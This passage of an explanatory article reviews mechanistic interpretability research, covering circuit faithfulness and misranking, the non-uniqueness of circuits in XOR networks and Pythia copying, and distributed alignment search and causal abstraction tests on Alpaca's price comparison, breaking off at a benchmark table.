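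*Independence* means that once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's score on a prompt should carry no information about the full model's score on the same prompt.

*Minimality* means that removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. For the irrelevant connections, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those paths.

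The tests covered two Tracr models and four circuits that people had found by hand. Two of those circuits, the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, are in GPT-2 small. The other two are in much smaller models. One is an induction circuit, which continues repeated text, and the other completes Python documentation.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
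| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The indirect-object and greater-than circuits failed every test, despite their original faithfulness scores of 87% and 89%. However, a circuit can fail the equivalence test over small differences, because the test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores the margin. A circuit that scores slightly lower on every prompt fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest passes. A pass means only that the test detected no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss one.

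The minimality failures are easier to interpret. The researchers could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so their scores were not due to luck. Removing either circuit also did more damage than removing an equally large random part of the model. But with resampling, removing either circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. This may be because resampling every activation reproduces the run on the other prompt, while resampling only some of them mixes two runs. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

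### Misranking

A low score can still be useful if better circuits reliably score higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether they do, using two measures:

- Faithfulness, F, is the negative KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's on 100 validation prompts. They calculated it with resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation.
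- Held-out behaviour, Q, is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts. They always calculated it with resampling, using activations from three other prompts each time. For greater-than, Q is instead how often the circuit picks a valid year.

Take two circuits of the same size and call the one with the higher Q the better circuit, B, and the other the worse one, W. A *misranking* occurs when

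Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

so that anyone choosing by faithfulness would pick the circuit that reproduces the model's answers less often.

Geng and colleagues used ten InterpBench models and four tasks whose circuits people had found by hand (indirect objects, greater-than, Python documentation and acronyms). To keep search methods out of the first experiment, they made candidate circuits by editing these known ones. They replaced some connections with the same number from outside the circuit, ranging from a single swap to 75% of the circuit. For acronyms, they swapped whole attention heads.

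With resampling, they found that faithfulness misranked some pairs of edited circuits on all 14 tasks, from 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs. For greater-than, it misranked 4.4% of pairs with resampling but 53.4% with zero ablation, which is worse than choosing at random. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness gave valid years 25.5 percentage points less often. But when the researchers compared the published indirect-object circuit with its edited versions, zero ablation did better than mean ablation, with 3.9% of pairs misranked rather than 33.9%.

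They then ran four search methods 30 times on each task and compared the distinct circuits that each method returned. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep, much as edge pruning does. These are the misranking rates for the four tasks with hand-found circuits:

| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
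| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Using logit or probability differences instead of KL divergence gave similar overall rates. In the InterpBench models, the rates with resampling were lower, between 2.5% and 16.2%.

Most mistakes under resampling were small, with a median loss of 0.67 percentage points among the 959 misranked pairs behind the first column. On three of the four tasks, Q is calculated from 300 answers (100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations), so a loss of 0.67 points is two answers. Since F comes from a different set of prompts, many of these reversals may reflect sampling noise between nearly equal circuits. Only 36 of the 959 pairs had a loss of 5 points or more. With zero ablation, 506 of 2,192 misranked pairs had losses that large, which are harder to attribute to noise.

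### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking partly to *context distortion*. Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so they may compute something different from what they compute in the full model. The same replacements can affect two circuits differently.

Here is a small invented example. A model receives a signal x, which is 1 on the prompt of interest and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. It also carries a signal s, which is 5 on every prompt. Two components use these signals:

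first component = 4 × max(0, x + s − 5)

second component = x

The output is their sum, so the full model gives 4 + 1 = 5 on the prompt of interest. Circuit B keeps only the connection from x to the first component, and circuit W keeps only the connection from x to the second.

| Replacement for everything else | Output of B | Output of W | Closer to the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values from the counterfactual prompt | 4 | 1 | B |
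| Zero | 0 | 1 | W |
| Zero, but with s restored to 5 | 4 | 1 | B |

B keeps the connection responsible for most of the output. Zero ablation makes B look useless because the first component needs s to work, even though s never varies and carries no information about the answer. Resampling avoids the problem in this example but may not in a real model, because an activation that is normal on one prompt can be abnormal on another.

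### Restoring the missing signals

To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs of circuits from the search results that differed in Q by at least 0.5 points and were misranked on both the validation and the held-out prompts. They left both circuits in each pair unchanged but restored some of the excluded signals to their values in the full model, as in the last row of the example. They tried ten random sets of signals at each of five sizes, from 80% of the receiving components down to 5%, usually choosing each smaller set from a larger one that had worked.

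In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one set reversed the ranking on both groups of prompts. The smallest sets worked in 60 cases, typically by restoring the inputs to a single component. Reversals on the validation prompts usually also occurred on the held-out prompts, so most were not accidents of particular prompts.

The 96% figure does not establish how often context distortion causes misranking, because each case allowed up to 50 attempts and there were no matched random controls. If restoring a random set of signals had a 10% chance of reversing any ranking, at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed 99.5% of the time. The attempts were not independent, but the calculation shows why a control is needed. One possible control is to apply the same procedure to correctly ranked pairs. If it reversed those just as often, the result would show that rankings are easily disturbed, not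 that restoring signals corrects them. The restored signals may also supply information that the circuit should have computed itself, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge.

### Does the higher Q belong to the true mechanism?

Q compares answers, and it obtains the circuit's answers by resampling everything outside the circuit. It therefore does not measure the intact model's mechanism, and context distortion can affect it too. When F also uses resampling, both measures depend on the same kind of altered context. They can still disagree because F covers the whole probability distribution while Q counts only the chosen answers, and because they use different prompts. When F uses zero ablation, a misranking shows that zeroing and resampling rank the circuits differently, but determining which circuit is closer to the mechanism requires other evidence.

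The InterpBench models provide some of that evidence. Their known circuits scored between 97.3% and 100% on Q, and replacing more of a circuit usually lowered its score. In one model, zero ablation misranked the known circuit and an edited version in 129 of 180 pairs, with an average loss of 61 points. That is a serious failure if Q is right, but the test favours Q because Gupta and colleagues trained these models to depend only on the known circuit under resampling, and had already found that zeroing components outside it could change the output. This objection doesn't apply to the greater-than result in GPT-2 small, which wasn't trained this way.

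Q can also fail to distinguish the known circuit from others. In another InterpBench model, circuits with 75% of their connections replaced still gave the full model's answer 90.2% of the time, compared with 97.3% for the known circuit. In a third model, EAP-IG found 30 different circuits that averaged 100%, while the known circuit scored 97.8%. Those 30 may still contain the connections that matter, because Geng and colleagues had to expand the known circuit from 14 listed connections to 177 to reproduce its original behaviour. A model can also have more than one circuit for the same behaviour. Ranking the edited circuits by how much of the known mechanism they keep, instead of by their answers, would test more directly whether faithfulness picks the right circuit.

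## Copying in Pythia: does a behaviour have only one circuit?

Asking whether faithfulness picks the right circuit assumes that only one circuit is right. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could check every candidate circuit. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

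They ran every possible sub-network with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 sub-networks computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit that were consistent with the neurons' activity.

They also tried starting from an algorithm. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". For two candidate algorithms, they searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate values and tested each match with interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

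In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if the data and the modelling assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Méloux and colleagues extend the term to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria for validity. Here more than 45,000 explanations met the criteria, and most of them were incompatible with each other.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, which offers some hope for language models, since they learn many tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

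### Different circuits for the same task in language models

GPT-2 small has far too many sub-networks to enumerate, but researchers can search for circuits that differ from those already found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for the task of identifying indirect objects by penalising the reuse of connections from earlier circuits. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, ranked the correct name above the other name on every prompt. They shared 96 connections, about twice as many as expected by chance. Twenty such circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

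Some of this variety comes from the search objective, which required the circuits to choose the right name but not to match the model's other predictions. When Chen and colleagues ran edge pruning with a similar objective, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their combined connections, compared with 34% when the circuits had to match the model's whole probability distribution.

A circuit may also reach the right answer in a way that the intact model doesn't. One circuit with three connections, running from the word embeddings through the first MLP block and head 10.7 to the output, chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Head 10.7 is one of the Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logits of names. Without the components that normally direct its attention, it may lower the repeated name's logit twice.

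Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied 12 neurons at a time to make it feasible to check all 4,096 of their subsets. The prompts were two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose first step gives Simba and whose second gives the answer, Scar. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from a question about the first step often made the model prefer that step's answer, in this case "Simba". This worked on 28 questions across three small models, and on 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the model's preference.

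Such alternatives existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model was less confident, but only 4 of the 13 on which it was more confident. Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two groups after seeing some of the results. Still, the pattern is plausible, because when a model only slightly favours one answer, a small change in any of several places can switch it to another.

### The copying experiment

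Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five again. The model should continue with the target, as it would continue "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The counterfactual prompts replace the repeated words with different random words, so there is no earlier sequence to match.

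They measured word frequency in The Pile, the public dataset used to train the Pythia models. They then made four frequency bands of 703 lowercase words each, matched for length, and a control condition that drew on all four bands in proportion to frequency. They ran ACDC three times per condition, with new prompts each time, in each of five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits.

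At first the circuits looked specialised by word frequency. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were bigger. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while those from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on rare words. Larger models also tended to have a smaller share of connections that appeared in every condition.

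But repeated searches on the same band also found different circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three searches on a band. The circuits still worked about as well on each other's prompts as on their own, so much of the structural variation did not affect accuracy.

The same was true across bands. The table's second column gives the average share of a circuit's connections that appeared in all five conditions, and the other columns give the circuits' accuracy.

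| Pythia model | Connections in all conditions | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 74% | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 51% | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 36% | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 39% | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 27% | 88% | 86% |

Bayat Makou and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a circuit's remaining connections added to the core found in all five conditions:

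transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the circuit's own condition

A ratio of 1 means that the connections help every condition equally. The ratio was 0.97 (0.733/0.756) in the largest model and 0.81 in the smallest. The test probably added every connection outside the core, although the paper describes the added connections as those found in only one condition. The gains equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, yet in a separate analysis in the paper, connections found in only one condition add almost nothing. If the test did add every connection outside the core, it would restate the results in the table.

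The advantage on a circuit's own condition was small but statistically detectable. It disappeared with zero ablation, but this is weak evidence because zeroing reduced the three largest models' accuracy to near chance.

### The shared core and the interchange test

The connections found in all five conditions were not enough to do the task well. They recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. But connections found in three or more conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters.

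One would expect this if the model has several usable routes and each search keeps only some of them. Keeping only the connections that every search chose can break all the routes, whereas a majority vote leaves enough routes intact.

The core contained a high proportion of the previous-token and induction heads, which together find the earlier sequence and copy the word that followed it. In the 1-billion-parameter model, every head classified as an induction head was in the core.

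Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the models represented rare and common words interchangeably. They took the residual stream at the final position of one prompt, put it into a run on a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model now gave the first prompt's target word. Models with more than 70 million parameters did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. Swaps within a band worked equally well, to within 0.4 percentage points.

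These results come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models and the third-to-last in the other two. By then, the state may already contain the answer. The test shows that the models store the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but it is weaker evidence about how the models found it.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

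Suppose a circuit includes the connection from an attention head to MLP block 9, but not the head's connections to blocks 10 and 11. *Edge-level evaluation* preserves only the connection to block 9 and replaces what the head sends through its other connections. *Source-level evaluation* preserves everything the head sends, because at least one of its connections is in the circuit.

In the largest model, the core found in all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points. A source-level test restores many of the connections on which circuits disagree, so it can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect and hide the differences between circuits.

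Miller and colleagues' retest of the indirect-object circuit showed that edge-level scores are not always lower. They measured logit difference, which can be larger for a circuit than for the full model, while the copying study measured accuracy.

### A control with two known mechanisms

These tests might be unable to detect a real difference between mechanisms. To find out, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The opening token determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised.

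Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of those, removing attention heads impaired copying but not memory, while removing MLP blocks impaired memory but not copying. The researchers ran their full procedure on these six. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their combined connections, while circuits for different rules shared 21%. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, so the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

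The procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms that use largely separate components. The six models had already passed a test for that separation, so the control doesn't show whether the procedure would detect a subtler difference in a pretrained language model.

The researchers also acknowledge that the main experiment could reliably detect only own-condition advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC either keeps a connection at every token position or removes it at all of them, so the circuits wouldn't show if two bands used the same connection at different positions. The experiment didn't examine features inside a component.

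A smaller test on subject-verb agreement gave similar results for transfer and the shared core, but circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search is unstable and that different circuits can do the same job. They don't claim to have shown that the models have several independent copying mechanisms.

### What averaging over prompts can hide

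The copying prompts all have the same form, and the same components may do different things when the form changes. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt. They started with the components that directly affect the answer and worked backwards, identifying which earlier outputs caused each attention head to attend where it did.

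In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters based on whether the correct name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller clusters based on the wording of the prompt. Name Mover Head 9.9 appeared in both of GPT-2 small's clusters but received different signals in each. When the correct name came second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the signal marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. When the correct name came first, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure.

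A list of connections would miss this difference, because the same connection can carry different information. However, a language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call these descriptions suggestive. They also didn't test whether a circuit from one cluster works on prompts from the other. In Pythia's copying circuits, the apparent specialisation disappeared under that kind of test.

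Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits transfer between tasks. They first studied two tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, addition and identifying which object was in a box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A single search on an equal mixture of the two tasks returned a circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. These high scores did not reveal that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

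They then compared variants within four tasks, changing features such as wording or the number of people in a sentence. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer in only one direction may just mean that one variant needs additional components, so the seven pairs with no transfer in either direction are the strongest evidence of different mechanisms.

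To avoid mixing mechanisms, Rai and colleagues group prompts before searching for circuits. They estimate how much each connection matters on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar estimates, and run an ordinary circuit search on each cluster. The clustering separated different tasks completely and largely separated the variants in the seven two-way failures. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses to test.

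### Three responses to non-uniqueness

Researchers could accept that a behaviour has a class of equivalent circuits and stop looking for a single correct one. Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable if the goal is to predict or control the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes this idea more formal by comparing two explanations through the full family of circuits that could implement each. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the connections that most of them select.

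But researchers have to show that the circuits are equivalent. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small with thousands of combinations of published settings. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and agreement in what the circuits did was close to chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect). The most common result placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late ones.

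These circuits are not a fair sample of good explanations, though, because a third had only ten connections and about half qualified by how much damage removing them caused, a test that a circuit can pass without being able to perform the task on its own. Mahale's result shows that reasonable settings can produce conflicting explanations, but it doesn't rule out that circuits that each reproduce the behaviour are equivalent.

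Another response is to add criteria for choosing between circuits. Choosing the smallest won't always help, as an example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows. Suppose A and B both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either is 1. With excluded parts set to zero, A alone, B alone and the two together all reproduce the output, so two circuits tie for smallest. But if we set B to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only A outputs 0. A similar change to A rules out the circuit with only B. The correct circuit in this case is the largest, because only the circuit containing both passes every test.

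Finally, researchers can describe what a model computes instead of where it computes it. The 75 copying circuits differ in their connections, but they are all compatible with "find the earlier sequence and output the word that followed it". This description avoids disagreements about which connections to list, but more than one algorithm can still fit. Two different algorithms passed every test in the XOR network, and more flexible ways of matching algorithms to activations let even more pass. To choose between algorithms, researchers need interventions for which the algorithms would produce different outputs.

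## Price comparison in Alpaca: testing a stated algorithm

A language model could determine whether a price lies between two bounds by comparing the price with each bound or by measuring how far it is from the midpoint. Both algorithms always give the right answer, so the model's answers can't show which one it uses. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested four candidate algorithms in Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

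Each prompt told Alpaca to say yes if an amount lay between a lower and an upper bound, and no otherwise. The prices ranged from $0.00 to $9.99. The researchers kept the two bounds $2.50 to $7.50 apart because Alpaca made too many mistakes with smaller or larger gaps. With gaps in that range, 85% of its answers were correct.

The candidates differ in what the model works out before it answers:

- *Left boundary*: whether the amount is above the lower bound. The answer is yes if it is and the amount is also below the upper bound.
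- *Left and right boundary*: whether the amount is above the lower bound and, separately, whether it is below the upper bound. The answer is yes if both are true.
- *Midpoint distance*: the midpoint of the two bounds. The answer is yes if the amount is no further from the midpoint than half the distance between the bounds.
- *Bracket identity*: the two bounds, stored together as one interval. The answer is yes if the amount falls inside it.

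The first two are not rivals, since the first just leaves one of the two checks unspecified.

### Interchange interventions

An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding activity in the network. An *alignment map* specifies which part of the network's activity corresponds to each variable.

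Researchers test this with interchange interventions. They run both the algorithm and the network on one prompt, the *base*, but set one variable to the value it has on another prompt, the *source*. They then check whether the algorithm and the network give the same answer.

Here is an invented pair of prompts that separates the candidates:

- Base: is $3.00 between $4.00 and $8.00? (No.)
- Source: is $7.00 between $5.00 and $9.00? (Yes.)

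| Algorithm | Variable | Base value | Source value | Answer to the base prompt after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Above the lower bound? | False | True | Yes, because $3.00 is below $8.00 |
| Left and right boundary | Above the lower bound? | False | True | Yes, because both checks are now true |
| Midpoint distance | Midpoint | $6.00 | $7.00 | No, because $3.00 is $4.00 away and the limit is $2.00 |
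| Bracket identity | Interval | $4.00–$8.00 | $5.00–$9.00 | No, because $3.00 is outside the new interval |

The boundary algorithms predict that swapping the relevant part of Alpaca's activity will make it answer that $3.00 is between $4.00 and $8.00, even though that answer is arithmetically wrong.

*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. A score of 1 over all pairs of prompts means the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment map. Lower scores should be compared with a baseline, because many swaps are uninformative. For example, if the amount is above the lower bound in both prompts, the boundary algorithms predict no change, so a swap that has no effect will count as a match.

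### Learning where the variable is

At each token and layer, Alpaca's residual stream contains 4,096 numbers, and a variable may not have its own neurons. Suppose two neurons have activations a and b, and the network stores one variable in a + b and another in a − b. The activations are (3, 1) on the base prompt and (−1, 3) on the source prompt. To change only the first variable, we need a sum of 2 (from the source) and a difference of 2 (from the base), which gives (2, 0). Copying either neuron's activation from the source would change both variables.

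*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for such combinations by learning a rotation of the activation space:

1. Record the activation at one layer and token on the base prompt and on the source prompt.
2. Multiply both by an orthogonal matrix R, which changes the axes without stretching anything.
3. Replace some of the base prompt's new coordinates with the source prompt's.
4. Undo the rotation and let the network finish.
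5. Adjust R to make the answer that the algorithm predicts more probable, and repeat with other pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

new activation = R⁻¹((1 − M) ∘ Rh_base + M ∘ Rh_source)

where h_base and h_source are the two activations, M has a 1 for every coordinate to swap and a 0 for the others, and ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate.

In the original version, researchers had to choose in advance how many coordinates to swap. For an activation with 1,024 dimensions, trying every number could take 1,024 separate searches. Wu and colleagues' version, *Boundless DAS*, learns the number along with the rotation. The entries of M start as fractions between 0 and 1, with a gradual boundary between swapped and unswapped coordinates. Training moves the boundary and sharpens it until every entry is close to 0 or 1.

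The method's power is also a reason for caution, because training adjusts the 16.8 million numbers in a 4,096 × 4,096 rotation to make the proposed algorithm fit.

### The two algorithms that fitted

Wu and colleagues searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, at every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. They ran each search three times and reported the best result. The last column gives the approximate score with a random rotation instead of a learned one.

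| Algorithm | Best accuracy | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The boundary algorithms beat the baseline by about 0.4, while the others beat it by only about 0.1. Unlike the others, the boundary checks aligned well in a few places in the network and badly elsewhere. They seemed to be complete at one token around layer 10 and reappeared later at the final token, where Alpaca answers. Where the search succeeded, each variable needed only 5–10% of the activation space.

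Alpaca's mistakes limit these scores, since the algorithms always give the right answer. But mistakes can't explain the whole shortfall, because the left-and-right algorithm scored only 0.88 even on prompts that Alpaca answered correctly. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered incorrectly, the algorithm scored 0.71, with high scores in mostly the same places in the model. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism in both cases and narrowly misses the right output when it answers incorrectly.

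The result also depends on which algorithms the researchers thought of, and a fifth might fit better. They note that even a perfect score would show that an algorithm correctly describes the model's causal structure, but perhaps not that it is the only correct description.

### Robustness checks and a random network

A rotation with millions of parameters might fit the training prompts without finding anything the model uses, so the researchers tested the learned rotations, unchanged, on different prompts.

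A rotation learned for the left-boundary algorithm with the bounds fixed at $5.49 and $8.49 had an accuracy of 0.94 on those bounds and 0.95 when tested with $2.51 and $5.51. This is the expected result if the rotation had isolated a truth value rather than something about particular prices.

Accuracy for the left-and-right algorithm fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 when they put 20 irrelevant passages in front of the instruction. It was also 0.83 when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". With the new answer words, the alignment changed mainly in the last layers at the final token, where the model presumably turns the result of the comparison into a specific word.

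They also ran the search on the first layer of a LLaMA model with random weights, which couldn't do the task. Depending on the token, accuracy ranged from 0% to 69%. Always giving the most common answer would score 66%, so the best rotation could push the model towards "yes" or "no" but couldn't distinguish between them. They could make the model favour "dog" and "give" in the same way. The random model's accuracy fell to 0% on every robustness check and when they applied the rotation to a second random model.

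This control is a good reason to distrust a moderate score on its own. Wu and colleagues expect this kind of accidental structure to be more common in very large models, so the checks should matter more when the method is applied to them.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention leaves everything outside the aligned variable at its base value. If the rest of the network carries information that the algorithm ignores, the test may never reveal it.

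*Causal scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, is stricter because it replaces at once everything that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable. To scrub the left-and-right algorithm on a prompt where both checks are true, we would take the activity for the first check from a random prompt where that check is also true, do the same for the second check with a different prompt, and take everything else from unrelated prompts. The answer should stay the same if the hypothesis is right, but if the model relies on anything else, such as the exact price, the replacement scrambles that information and performance falls.

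The Redwood researchers used causal scrubbing to test the usual account of induction heads in a two-layer language model. This account says the heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. When the researchers scrubbed everything the account treats as irrelevant, only about 35% of the heads' contribution to the model's predictions remained. A more general hypothesis preserved most of it. The usual account was partly right but left out much of what the heads did.

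### A theorem that fits any algorithm to any network

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the alignment map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activity. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

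1. One could list all the possible inputs one after another. This holds for text, since every input is a finite string of tokens.
2. No two inputs put a layer in the same state, so the network never loses information about its input. The researchers proved that this is almost certain for a transformer with random weights, if the weights and activations are exact real numbers.
3. At every layer, for each possible answer, some state would make the network give that answer.
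4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a coordinate of its own, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the correct answer to every input.

The theorem covers swaps between real inputs, the kind of intervention DAS uses. Its assumptions are fairly weak, though the second and third can fail in practice. For example, computers round numbers, and some models can't produce every token in their vocabulary.

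The proof constructs a suitable map one layer at a time. All the inputs can be listed, and each produces a different state, so all the states that occur can be listed too. There are more real numbers than items on any such list, so the map can give each state new coordinates, each of which identifies the entire input, like a serial number. The coordinate for "above the lower bound" then contains that truth value, but only because it contains everything else about the prompt.

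Swapping that coordinate between two prompts produces a mixture, with one serial number from the source and the others from the base. No ordinary prompt produces this mixture, so the map can turn it back into any network state that isn't already in use. The mixture identifies both prompts, and therefore the answer the algorithm predicts. By the third assumption, some state makes the network give that answer. The map turns the mixture into one of those states, so the swap succeeds.

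The earlier example combines "$7.00 between $5.00 and $9.00" with "$3.00 between $4.00 and $8.00". A map built for the boundary algorithm turns this mixture into a state that produces "yes", while one built for the midpoint algorithm turns it into a state that produces "no". Both maps get a perfect score on the same network because each one looks up the required answer and the network only has to output it.

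### Perfect scores on random networks

The theorem shows that such a map exists but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, using reversible neural networks for the non-linear ones.

The experiment used the indirect-object task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the two names came in the same order both times (A and B, then A gives something to B) or in the opposite order (A and B, then B gives something to A). With a non-linear map at the middle layer, models with random weights reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy at every size.

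A random model can't do the task, so it violates the theorem's fifth assumption. A flexible map still produced perfect agreement between the model and an algorithm for the task, a result the theorem doesn't cover.

They also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. The model began to learn the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% from the start. Simpler non-linear maps reached perfect scores only later in training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

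In a smaller experiment, a network took two pairs of inputs and had to answer yes if the inputs matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the variables seemed easy to find in the early layers and harder to find in the third. With non-linear maps, that difference vanished, so the conclusion about where the network computes the variables had depended on the choice of map. One algorithm stayed at about 50% even with the non-linear map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist. The researchers think the map they used was too small.

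### Which maps should count?

One reply is that the map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting. Building it requires knowing every input in advance, and it isn't guaranteed to work on new ones. Sutter and colleagues make this point themselves. When they trained a map for the indirect-object task on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. The rotation that Wu and colleagues found in a random network also failed when the prompts changed.

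An ordinary test set isn't enough, however. The perfect scores on random models came from prompts that were new to the map but used familiar names. The test has to change the content in ways that shouldn't affect the algorithm.

Researchers can also restrict the map to linear functions, as DAS does. The proof then fails, because a rotation can't assign an arbitrary network state to every mixture. However, the method can miss a variable that the model stores non-linearly, so a low score could mean either that the algorithm is wrong or that the map is too simple. Using the results as evidence that models store information linearly would also be circular.

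How much this restriction matters depends on how often language models store variables non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a non-linearly represented causal variable in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do have them. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The other paper counts this as a multidimensional linear feature, which a rotation could still isolate. On that reading, the restriction has mattered little so far, but researchers who search mainly with linear methods will mostly find linear variables.

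Even linear maps can give misleading results. In the Pythia experiments, they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests the maps had learned part of the task themselves. A linear swap can also change the answer through a pathway that is normally dormant.

A compromise would be to allow non-linear maps but penalise their complexity. In the same debate about probes, researchers proposed several ways to trade accuracy against complexity but never settled on one. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect that the model stores the information linearly.

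I think the Alpaca result holds up against the objection, because the map was a rotation and still worked with new bounds and wording. Those transfers are better evidence for the boundary algorithms than the score of 0.86 is.

### Scores on the benchmark

In the second track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the creators specify variables, and each method has to find them in a model's activations. The table gives Arad and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1 8B, as interchange-intervention accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers and sets of counterfactual prompts. The first three variables are facts about a city. The fourth is whether to carry a 1 when adding two-digit numbers, and the last two belong to multiple-choice questions.

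| What the method swaps | Continent | Country | Language | Carry | Position of the answer | Answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
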